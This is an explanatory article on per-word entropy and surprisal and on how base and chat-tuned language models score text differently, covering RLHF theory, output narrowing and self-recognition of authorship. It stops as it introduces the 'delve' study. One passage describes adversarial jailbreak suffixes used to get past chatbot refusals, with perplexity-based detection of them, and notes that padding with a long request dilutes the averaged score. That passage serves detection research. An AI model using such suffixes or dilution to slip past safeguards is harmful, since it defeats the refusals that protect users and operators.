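# Per-word entropy and what it shows when base and chat-tuned language models score the same text

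## What per-word entropy measures and how it is computed

Per-word entropy measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, averaged over the text's words. The lower the probabilities the model gives to the words as they come, the higher the score. Researchers often describe the score as how "surprised" the model is, but this is shorthand for a calculation on probabilities and doesn't imply an inner state.

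The idea goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated the entropy of printed English in 1951 by having people guess the next letter of a passage. More recently, researchers have used it to compare two versions of one model. They score the same text with the model before and after the training that made it a chatbot, and treat the difference as evidence about what that training did. The best-known example is research into why chatbots overuse words such as "delve". The strength of this evidence depends on exactly what goes into the score.

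### Next-token probabilities, base models and chat models

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Real vocabularies are far larger and are made up of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens and averages 4.79 characters per token on ordinary web text, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026).

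Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and the result is a base model. A base model may well respond to a question with another question, since web pages often list several in a row. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into a chat model, which many papers call an "instruct model". Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to instructions, and preference alignment, in which people choose the better of two candidate answers and further training makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. The best-known form of preference alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

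A chat model still predicts the next token. It normally keeps its base model's architecture and tokenizer, so both models split a given text into the same tokens. Chat tuning changes the weights, so each model assigns its own probability to every token. The next section explains these changes.

### Surprisal and its average

To score a text, a researcher feeds it to the model and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model generates nothing, and each prediction rests on the true preceding text. So a researcher can score anything at all, whoever wrote it. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability:

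surprisal(tᵢ) = −log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, a token with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10 bits. In the toy example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits, and "that" would have had 3.64 bits.

Logarithms are convenient here because they turn products into sums. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what precedes it (the chain rule), so the surprisals of the tokens add up to the surprisal of the text. Jurafsky and Martin carry their example one step further: with "all" in place, the model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The two words together have a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or 0.34, and a surprisal of 1.18 + 0.38 = 1.56 bits. Over two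 words, that is 0.78 bits per word. For a text of N tokens and W words, the general formula is

per-word entropy = −(1/W) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), with the sum running over all N tokens.

Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives the model's cross-entropy on the text, which is also the loss that pretraining minimises on the training corpus. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. Lascarides gives the usual interpretation in *FNLP lecture 6*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Edinburgh: a cross-entropy of 6 bits is a perplexity of 2⁶ = 64, the same uncertainty as a choice among 64 equally likely outcomes.

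Some papers use natural logarithms and measure entropy in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that changing the base multiplies every score by the same constant and doesn't change their order. Scores from different papers can be compared directly only if they are in the same unit.

### From the entropy of a source to the score of one text

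The word "entropy" belongs in the first place to a source of text and not to any single text. Suppose that a source (English-speaking novelists, say) produces each possible sequence of n words with some probability p. The entropy of those sequences is the average of −log p over all of them, each sequence weighted by its probability. Dividing by n gives an entropy per word, and letting n grow without limit gives the entropy rate of the source:

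H = lim −(1/n) Σ p(w₁ … wₙ) log p(w₁ … wₙ), with the sum running over every possible sequence.

Nobody can compute the entropy rate directly, because the true probabilities are unknown and the sum covers every possible sequence. A vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows about 10⁵⁰ sequences of only ten tokens. The Shannon-McMillan-Breiman theorem removes the need for the sum when the source is stationary and ergodic. Stationary means that the source's probabilities do not depend on position in the sequence, and ergodic means roughly that one long enough sample shows every pattern in its proper proportion. For such a source, −(1/n) log p(w₁ … wₙ) computed on a single sample converges to the entropy rate as the sample grows.

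The score of one text has no factor p in front of the logarithm, because a sample drawn from the source already contains each pattern about as often as its probability predicts. An entropy formula that includes this factor describes an average over possibilities. Multiplying each observed token's log probability by its own probability would give neither quantity.

The true p is still unknown, and a language model supplies a substitute, m. Under similar conditions, −(1/n) log m(w₁ … wₙ) converges to the cross-entropy of the source and the model, which is the surprisal one should expect from m on text that p produced. A line of algebra splits it in two:

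Σ p log(1/m) = Σ p log(1/p) + Σ p log(p/m)

The sum Σ p log(1/p) is the entropy of the source. The sum Σ p log(p/m) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the source's exactly. Expected surprisal is therefore the unpredictability of the text plus a penalty for the model's errors, and the two can't be separated using the score alone. Lascarides makes this point with an exercise that asks whether a cross-entropy of 5.2 on some corpus is good. We can't tell, because the corpus may be easy or the model may be good.

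Comparing two models on the same text gets round part of this difficulty. The entropy of the source appears in both scores and cancels, so the expected difference between a chat model's score and its base model's is

D(source ‖ chat) − D(source ‖ base),

where D stands for the divergence. The comparison thus measures which model's probabilities lie closer to whatever produced the text. It is a statement about prediction only. A chat model that scores human prose worse than its base model need not be a worse model in any other respect. Schaeffer and Koyejo looked at 85 versions of one network that differed in their tokenizers and found only weak correlations between surprisal per byte and performance on four benchmarks; the strongest, on a set of mathematics problems, was −0.30.

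Real text meets the theorem's conditions only approximately. Natural language is not stationary, because the probability of a word can depend on text arbitrarily far back, and a 200-word scientific abstract is a short sample. The score of one short text is therefore best treated as a noisy estimate. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to score 925 Reddit stories of roughly 100 to 2,500 tokens each. Scores varied widely among short stories and less as length increased, so studies that compare models or kinds of text need many texts.

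### Surprisal is not uncertainty

"Entropy" also names a property of the model's prediction before the next token arrives. This predictive entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the average surprisal (−log p) over all candidate tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (Clark, Oh and Schuler, 2025) uses both entropy and surprisal to predict how long people take to read a word, and distinguishes entropy, which depends only on the context, from the surprisal of a word already observed.

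An invented example shows how far the two can diverge. After the words "The soup was", suppose that only four continuations are possible, and that a base model and the chat model made from it assign these probabilities:

| Next word | Base: probability | Base: surprisal (bits) | Chat: probability | Chat: surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.4 | 1.32 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| cold | 0.3 | 1.74 | 0.05 | 4.32 |
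| salty | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.03 | 5.06 |
| thin | 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.02 | 5.64 |
| Predictive entropy | | 1.85 | | 0.62 |

The chat model's predictive entropy is 0.62 bits, against 1.85 for the base model. But if the next word is "salty", the chat model's surprisal is 5.06 bits and the base model's is 2.32. The chat model puts most of its probability on one word, which leaves little for the others, and surprisal rises steeply as probability approaches zero. If the next word is "hot", the chat model has the lower surprisal. So "the chat model has lower entropy" and "the chat model has higher entropy on this text" can both be true, if the first refers to predictive entropy and the second to surprisal. Readers can't tell which is meant when a paper reports only "entropy".

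If many such sentences come from a source that matches the base model's probabilities, the base model's expected surprisal is 1.85 bits. The chat model's is 2.93 bits, which is the same 1.85 plus a divergence of 1.09, allowing for rounding. If the source matches the chat model instead, the expected surprisal is 0.62 bits for the chat model and 1.41 bits for the base model. The chat model's output therefore has lower average surprisal under the base model than the base model's own output does, because it is mostly "hot", which is also the base model's most probable word. So a low score under a base model does not mean that the base model would usually have produced the text.

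Surprisal and predictive entropy tend to rise and fall together on ordinary prose. Scheibner and colleagues computed both for four models and found that, at long context, the averages agreed closely in three of them. In the fourth, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, predictive entropy was systematically lower than surprisal, which means the model's predictions were more confident than the text justified.

The gap between surprisal and predictive entropy can be extreme on strange text. The blog post *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy* examines adversarial suffixes, strings of near-gibberish that attackers append to a request to get past a chatbot's refusals. Under the older model GPT-2, surprisal and predictive entropy rise and fall together through the plain-language request. In the suffix, surprisal rises sharply even at positions where predictive entropy is low.

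The post also shows that an average can hide a few very improbable words in a long text, which is a reason to look at individual words as well. It models a typical attack as a request of about 14 tokens with a perplexity of 10, followed by a suffix of 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. The average for the whole prompt is then about 10.8 bits per token. If the same suffix follows a request of 972 tokens, the average is 3.6 bits, barely above the 3.3 bits of the request alone.

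### Words, tokens and bytes

The score depends on whether the total surprisal is divided by the number of tokens, words or bytes. A text with a total surprisal of 300 bits, 200 tokens and 150 words scores 1.5 bits per token and 2.0 bits per word. If the text is 900 bytes long (in English, a byte is nearly always one character), it scores 0.33 bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) converts a per-token loss in nats into bits per byte by dividing it by the natural logarithm of 2 and multiplying by the number of tokens per byte.

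When a base model and a chat model with the same tokenizer score the same text, the token and word counts are the same for both, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the sign of the difference between their scores or the ratio of the scores. When comparing different texts, however, the choice of unit can change which one scores as more predictable. For example, a second text of 150 words, which the tokenizer splits into 220 tokens, might have a total surprisal of 310 bits. It is more predictable than the text above per token (1.41 bits against 1.5) but less predictable per word (2.07 against 2.0). Long and rare words tend to split into more tokens, so such reversals can occur between texts that differ in vocabulary.

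Comparing models with different tokenizers is harder still. Jurafsky and Martin advise against comparing their perplexities, and Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte, which many researchers use as a neutral unit, also depends on the tokenizer. They consider untrained models, which spread probability evenly over the vocabulary. The surprisal per byte of such a model is the number of tokens per byte times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens and raises the logarithm, but the two effects do not cancel. On English web text, the score is best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Some of any difference between models from different families may therefore come from their tokenizers. This problem does not arise when comparing a base model with its own chat version.

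Linguists have no agreed definition of a word, as Pimentel and Meister (2024) note in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*; "mother-in-law" is one word by some criteria and several by others. In practice, most researchers split text at spaces and punctuation. When a word spans several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, and its surprisal is the sum of their surprisals. For example, if a tokenizer splits "probability" into "prob" and "ability", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, the word's surprisal is 6.64 + 1 = 7.64 bits.

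That rule is wrong for many common models. In the GPT family and others, the space between two words belongs to the token that follows it, so a word's own tokens don't mark where it ends. The product for "prob" is therefore the probability that the next word begins with "prob", which includes "probability" and "problem". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than 1. Pimentel and Meister correct the error by multiplying the product by the probability that a new word starts right after this one, and dividing by the probability that a new word starts where this one does. When they repeated two earlier linguistic analyses with corrected values, the measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions did not change.

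The naive method assigns some surprisal to the wrong word, but this hardly changes the total for a whole text. Each word's correction multiplies by the same term that the next word's correction divides by, so all the terms cancel in the total except one at each end. The error therefore matters in studies of which words account for a difference between two models, but very little in studies that report one average per text.

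Computing the exact predictive entropy of the next word would require a sum over every word that can be built from tokens, so most studies compute it for the next token only. Clark and colleagues compared this shortcut with an estimate from 512 sampled words per position. The next-token values were consistently too low, and the shortfall was proportionally larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions.

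### Context length and the entropy of English

Surprisal falls as a model sees more of a document, because the earlier text establishes the topic, names and style. Scheibner and colleagues measured this on tens of thousands of long English web documents, using OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 8B and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves. Average surprisal per character was still falling after about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond the first thousand characters. A short text therefore tends to score higher than a long one of the same kind, and cutting a long document into pieces raises its score. A fair comparison uses texts of the same length and gives the model the same amount of context for each.

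If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits. Shannon used a guessing game to estimate that real English carries roughly 1 bit per character. With thousands of characters of context, Scheibner and colleagues estimate less than half a bit per character for some kinds of text. At about six characters per word, counting the space, that is under 3 bits per word, equivalent to choosing among fewer than eight equally likely options.

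Zhong and colleagues report a higher figure for their Reddit stories, 2.56 nats per token. This corresponds to 3.7 bits per token, a perplexity of 13 and, at three to four characters per token, about 1 bit per character. The two results are compatible because the stories are shorter and are fiction, and because both studies measure cross-entropy, which can only overestimate the entropy of the source. Genre alone also changes the figure considerably. Children's stories score lower than adult fiction in the work of Zhong and colleagues, and poetry scores higher in both studies. Any estimate of the entropy of English depends on both the texts and the model, and Scheibner and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of such differences comes from the texts themselves and how much from what the models saw in training.

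### With or without a chat template

The last choice, how to present the text, arises only for chat models. In normal use, software wraps a user's words in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers that show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. It usually also adds a system prompt at the start, a set of standing instructions that Jurafsky and Martin describe as "silently prepended". The template and system prompt are part of the context, so every probability in the formula depends on them. A researcher can give the chat model an abstract on its own, as the base model would receive it, or present it as the assistant's answer to a request. These are different measurements, even if the sum runs over the same tokens.

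Bare text is the simpler option. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026), which tests whether surprisal tracks how novel people judge a metaphor to be, gives both versions of each model the same input with no added instruction, so only the weights differ. However, a chat model may not behave much like a chat model outside its template. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.1-70B on how improbable input affects the spread of the model's next prediction. One fitted quantity was strongly negative for the chat model inside its template, but near zero for both the base model and the chat model when they read the same web text without a template. The templated condition used chat prompts instead of web text, so both the text and the template changed. The experiment also measured predictive entropy, not the surprisal of a fixed text.

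Generated text provides similar evidence. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) asked fourteen models to write a metaphor about time. With the template, most of their answers described time as a river or a weaver. Without it, they also used mirrors, architects, currencies and shadows.

If that pattern carries over to scoring, bare text will understate the effect of post-training in actual use. Wrapping the text in chat markers for the chat model alone mixes two effects, because the models then differ in input as well as weights. A researcher can separate these effects by scoring the chat model with and without the markers, or by giving the base model the same wrapped text, although the markers may have little meaning for a model that was never trained on them.

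## Why fine-tuning changes which texts surprise a model

A chat model and its base model can score the same text differently because their weights differ, or because the chat model received the text in an unfamiliar format. During post-training, supervised fine-tuning makes answers that resemble its training examples more probable, and reinforcement learning makes answers more or less probable according to their reward. Both also tend to concentrate the model's predictions on fewer continuations, which affects its scores even on text that wasn't used in training.

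### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning has the most direct effect because it minimises the total surprisal of the example answers, given their prompts. Developers typically count only the assistant's tokens, so this training doesn't directly teach the model to predict the prompts.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the example answers and of new answers that resemble them in wording, layout or tone, because the same weights produce all of the model's predictions. If a model learns to open its answers with "Certainly", other openings lose probability, including good ones. A chat model can therefore be worse than its base model at predicting text in general but better at predicting some of it. *BehaviorBox* (2025) reports that the perplexity of Llama 2's 7B chat model is more than 4 points above its base model's, yet the chat model is better at predicting conversational phrases.

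Chat models learn what an assistant-style answer looks like from examples, which are often written by other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the training data of Olmo 3, the next generation of the open OLMo models. Its reasoning version, Think, learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces generated by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The examples for its ordinary chat version, Instruct, came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A text may therefore score low under such a chat model partly because it resembles the output of another company's chatbot.

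### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the starting model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In RLHF, the reward function is usually a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Training on reward alone could lead the model to produce strange text that happens to score well, so the standard version subtracts a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model.

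Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let b be a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the probabilities p that maximise

Σ p(y|x) r(x, y) − b Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p_start(y|x)], with both sums running over every possible answer.

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new model from the starting model. To find the maximum, write r as b log exp(r/b) and merge the two sums into one:

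−b Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / (p_start(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/b))]

The expression in round brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z(x) = Σ p_start(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/b), turns it into one:

p_new(y|x) = p_start(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x)

The objective then equals b log Z(x) − b D(p ‖ p_new). The first term doesn't depend on p, and the divergence D reaches its minimum of zero only when p equals p_new. So p_new is the optimum. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives its effect on surprisal:

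surprisal_new(y) = surprisal_start(y) − [r(x, y)/b − log Z(x)]

An answer's surprisal falls by r/b − log Z(x), measured in nats. It falls if the reward is above b log Z(x) and rises if the reward is below it. This threshold is never lower than the average reward of the starting model's answers, because the exponential in Z gives extra weight to high rewards. With a very strong penalty, the threshold is close to that average. As the penalty weakens, the threshold approaches the reward of the best possible answer, so fewer answers become less surprising.

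Here is an invented case with only four possible answers. Surprisal is in bits.

| Answer | Reward | Start: probability | Start: surprisal | b = 1: probability | b = 1: surprisal | b = 0.25: probability | b = 0.25: surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.20 | 2.34 | 0.001 | 9.62 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.40 | 1.31 | 0.05 | 4.26 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.04 | 4.78 | 0.00001 | 16.39 |
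| D | 3 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0.36 | 1.46 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The starting model's average reward is 1.3. With b = 1, the threshold is 1.71, so answer A becomes more surprising although its reward is positive. With b = 0.25, the threshold rises to 2.44, and answer B becomes more surprising too. Only D becomes more likely, and the entropy over the four answers drops from 1.85 bits to 0.31.

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the new model's surprisals, because log Z(x) rises to match. Only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter. Suppose we compute the surprisal of answer 1 minus that of answer 2 under each model, then subtract the starting model's result from the new model's. The terms in Z cancel, which leaves (r₂ − r₁)/b. At the optimum, the two models' scores are therefore enough to recover how much more the training rewarded one answer than the other,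 up to the factor b. This works for total surprisal, but if the scores are per word and the answers differ in length, Z no longer cancels.

### How real training departs from the formula

The starting model is usually not the base model. Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer without a separate reward model, and its inventors derived it from the same optimum. If a single reward stage follows supervised fine-tuning, the drop in surprisal from the base model to the chat model is

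[surprisal_base(y) − surprisal_SFT(y)] + [r(x, y)/b − log Z(x)],

where SFT stands for the model after supervised fine-tuning. An answer can be less surprising to the chat model than to the base model even though the reward stage worked against it, because the first bracket was large. A comparison of the two end points can't separate the brackets. That takes the intermediate model, which many developers don't release.

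Training also stops before the optimum. The formula multiplies the probability of every high-reward answer by the same large factor, however rare the answer was. In practice, reinforcement learning adjusts the model using answers it has sampled, so it doesn't directly raise the probability of an excellent answer that never comes up in training. Some developers also drop the penalty. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning has no penalty, so b is zero and the formula doesn't apply.

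Another limit is that the formula covers only answers to prompts. It doesn't apply when researchers score an ordinary document, such as a scientific abstract, on its own, because nobody assigns a reward to such text. Fine-tuning still changes the text's probability as a side effect of changing the weights, but the formula can't predict whether that probability rises or falls.

### Narrowing of the whole distribution

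A well-documented side effect of post-training is that a model's predictions concentrate on fewer continuations. The weak-penalty columns of the table show how reward can cause this, and it can happen without the reward favouring any particular content. Suppose raters prefer whatever is already probable, so that r is the logarithm of p_start. The optimum is then p_start raised to the power 1 + 1/b and rescaled, which makes probable answers more probable and improbable ones less so. Lowering the sampling temperature for whole texts has the same effect. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses this reward in one of its derivations.

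Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing as a branching factor, the exponential of the model's average predictive entropy per token over its own answers. Like perplexity, it can be read as a number of equally likely options. They compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, stories, news articles, writing with banned words, and continuations of random strings. For each prompt they sampled 50 answers, drawing each token from the most probable ones that together held 90% of the probability.

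The chat models' branching factors were generally 2 to 5 times lower than the base models'. At some early positions, the branching factor fell from about 12 to 1.2, or from 3.6 bits of predictive entropy to 0.26. Post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation or prompt detail. However, only the chat models used chat templates, so these figures combine the effects of weights and format.

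The branching factor also tended to fall over the course of an answer in both base and chat models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the start of the context with random tokens. In both kinds of model, the branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model continued. The decline therefore comes mainly from the model conditioning on its own earlier output, while post-training sets the overall level and makes the early drop steeper.

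Post-training may mostly steer a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model's predictions would be narrow. In a test of this idea, the base model Llama-3-70B wrote answers, but whenever its top candidate for the next token had a low probability, the much smaller chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these substitutions came near the start, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. This is evidence that the base model already contained narrow continuations that a few words can bring out. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chat model stepped in exactly where the base model was least certain, and that alone may explain some of the drop.

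Researchers have also tried to find which training stage is responsible, and their results disagree. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured predictive entropy at successive stages of one model's training. Karouzos and colleagues instead measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, at each training stage of the 7B Olmo 3 models. The last two rows of the table give changes in this diversity as percentages of the base model's value.

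| Models | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | −42.3% | −20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | −14.9% | −25.6% |
| RLHFlow checkpoints (Yang and colleagues) | Branching factor | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 |
| One training chain (Liu) | Predictive entropy, nats | 1.175 to 1.055 | 1.055 to 0.776 |
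| Olmo 3 Think (Karouzos and colleagues) | Diversity of meaning | −62% | −4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (Karouzos and colleagues) | Diversity of meaning | −38% | −23% |

The most likely explanation is that the data matter more than the method. Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training, but Think's examples came from only two teacher models, and it lost most of its diversity immediately, leaving little for DPO to remove. Both ended with similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38% and 34%. Versions trained from the base model with only reinforcement learning kept 93%.

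Karouzos and colleagues found that some of the loss of diversity came from wrong answers disappearing. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. They also found that the narrowing was more in meaning than in vocabulary. On story writing, Think's variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on their scale, while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Token-level measures such as predictive entropy and surprisal don't distinguish new ideas from new phrasings. Liu found a similar mismatch in the model after DPO, which kept 66% of the base model's predictive entropy even though its repeated answers to a question more often all meant the same thing.

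### Entropy and the length of answers

A branching factor is an average per token, so it doesn't reflect the fact that chat models usually write longer answers. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that earlier work on narrowing overlooked this. Their alternative, canopy entropy, is the sum of the predictive entropy at every step of an answer, including the uncertainty about whether to stop, averaged over many answers. They prove that it equals the joint entropy of an answer's length and content. A model that is fairly certain at each step can still have high canopy entropy if its answers are long.

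The tests covered base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. Each model gave 100 answers to each of 100 prompts per task, with up to 4,000 tokens per answer. The branching factor fell from base to chat in all twelve comparisons, by between 6% (Qwen on mathematics) and 82% (Gemma on sentence completion). Canopy entropy fell in ten of them. The two exceptions were in story writing, where it rose by 2% for Qwen, which is within the margin of error, and by 29% for Gemma, from 692 to 892 nats. Gemma's branching factor in story writing fell from 8.7 to 2.2. Together, these figures imply that its average story grew from about 330 tokens to about 1,100.

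Cheng and colleagues also found that base models' longer answers mostly had less entropy per token than their shorter ones. Post-training raised the correlation between length and entropy per token in eleven of the twelve comparisons, most strongly for Qwen on coding, where it went from −0.41 to 0.61. It barely changed in the twelfth, Llama on sentence completion. In a regression that controlled for length and task, differences in entropy per token predicted differences in meaning between answers about three times as strongly after post-training as before. At the same entropy and length, however, chat models' answers were more alike in meaning than base models' answers.

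A chat model can concentrate its probability on far fewer words at each step and still have at least as many possible answers overall, if its answers are longer. Per-word entropy divides by length, so it reflects the narrower choice of words but not the added length.

### Narrowing and the loss on human text

All these measurements concern text the model wrote itself. On other text, narrower predictions raise surprisal only if the text departs often enough from the continuations the model favours. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) introduced entropy calibration, which compares surprisal on both kinds of text. A model is calibrated if its average surprisal on its own output equals its average surprisal on human text. If its own output scores higher, the model is underconfident and its writing drifts into incoherence, and if it scores lower, the model is overconfident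 and tends to repeat itself.

Cao and colleagues applied this test to models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a human-written story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers compared the entropy of these continuations with the model's loss on the real ones, using 5,000 examples of each kind of text. Base models were underconfident, and the gap between entropy and loss widened as the text grew longer. Larger models were hardly better on prose. The proposed explanation is that a model occasionally samples a rare token, which becomes part of the context and derails what follows.

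The rising entropy seems to contradict the falling branching factor that Yang and colleagues found in base models. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues excluded the least probable tokens at each sampling step, and those tokens would start a derailment.

For three of the families, Cao and colleagues also tested the chat versions. Instruction tuning generally lowered the entropy of the model's own output and raised its loss on human text. In the largest models, it lowered entropy too far and left them overconfident. Sampling from the base model at a temperature below 1 also lowered entropy and raised loss, which supports the view that post-training acts partly like lowering the temperature. The size of the change varied with model size, in ways that differed between families. Llama 3 was an exception because instruction tuning seemed to make its calibration worse. Cao and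 colleagues suspect a fault in the tokenizer's configuration, so those results may be poor evidence about Llama 3 itself.

In principle, a model's entropy can fall without raising its loss on human text, so the rise in surprisal is a result of current methods. Cao and colleagues prove that a model can become calibrated without any increase in loss, provided that another model can predict how uncertain the rest of a text will be after each candidate token. Their procedure is far too slow to use.

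### Text in an unfamiliar format

A chat model's predictions are narrower on some texts than on others. *From Simulation to Enaction* reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a median predictive entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers, so at a typical position it gives one next token almost all the probability. On web pages without a chat template, the median is 1.74 nats. The two cases differ in author, kind of text and format.

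A second experiment separates some of these factors. The same Llama chat model and four other chat models answered 20 prompts. Llama then read all the answers as the assistant's turn, as the user's turn, and with no template. In every format, its entropy was lower on its own answers than on the other models' answers, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy regardless of which model wrote the answers, and format had only a modest effect. Post-training therefore produced the strong dependence on format. When each of the five chat models read all the answers as assistant turns, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers.

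Unexpected input seems to explain part of this. A chat model's predictive entropy rises if its answer begins with text on a different topic from the one it would have produced. The effect of random tokens on the branching factor supports this explanation. A human-written text repeatedly continues in ways that the chat model gave a low probability, which widens the model's predictions, so the narrowing that the branching-factor results show on the model's own answers doesn't fully apply when it scores human text.

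The effect of the format also depends on the stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the 32B version of Olmo 3 had lower entropy on its own text than on other models' text only when the text was in the assistant's turn. In the other two formats, its entropy was higher on its own text. After DPO, it was lower on its own text in all three formats. A researcher who scores bare text with a model that has had only supervised fine-tuning could therefore miss an effect that would appear with the template.

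*LLM DNA* (2025) supports leaving out the chat template. It tries to identify which models descend from which by comparing their outputs, and removing the template from the chat models improved accuracy by 1 to 3%. The paper concludes that this makes comparisons with base models fairer. Removing the template is reasonable for tracing ancestry, which relies on similarities between related models, but it is less suited to measuring what post-training changed, because results without the template may understate those changes.

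### Surprise and claims of authorship

If post-training makes one kind of text especially predictable to a chat model, the model might use that predictability to judge whether it wrote something. Asvin G. (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*. He used system prompts to give the model 22 different characters, such as a librarian and a pirate, and had it write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each character. The model then read the summaries, either in character or as its default assistant, and had to say whether the author was "Me" or "Someone else".

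As the default assistant, the model gave "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 on its own summaries and close to zero on human-written ones. For the characters' summaries, this probability ranged from 0.05 for the pirate to 0.89 for the librarian. It varied with a gap in what the paper calls surprise, measured in the main analysis as predictive entropy. The gap is the model's entropy on a character's summary when it reads as the assistant, minus its entropy when it reads as that character. The larger the gap, the lower the probability of "Me" tended to be, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters.

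Low entropy alone can't explain which texts the model labels as its own. Its entropy is very low on famous passages it has memorised, such as those from Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, yet it labels them as someone else's work. It also labels the base model's summaries as its own about as confidently as the summaries it wrote itself, so these labels don't show whether a text came from before or after post-training.

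The same gap was a poor predictor when the model judged authorship as a strongly marked character, such as the pirate or the dragon. The assistant's entropy on the text minus that character's own entropy predicted its judgments better, whoever had written the text. When G. replaced the assistant in this comparison with each of 22 other characters, the assistant still ranked among the best three reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive characters. The paper speculates that the model compares the hypotheses "this character wrote it" and "the assistant wrote it" because post-training made the assistant the default. The main evidence is a set of correlations within a single model.

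An appendix describes a test of true surprisal in which a model answered a question about looking at the stars in the voices of a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The model then scored each answer twice, under the prompt that had produced it and under "You are a helpful assistant". Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was 2 to 3 times higher under the assistant prompt. The gap narrowed over the next several dozen tokens, as the answer itself made the character clear. The weights were identical in both cases, so the one-line change of prompt caused the difference. Short texts are affected most, because they end before the context can correct the mismatch.

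## Scientific abstracts scored by Llama 2-Base and Llama 2-Chat

If post-training makes some texts easier for a model to predict, a researcher can try to infer from a chat model's unusually low score that post-training favoured something in the text. Juzek and Ward (2024) introduced this use of per-word entropy in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, applying it to the words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific writing. They first had to identify those words.

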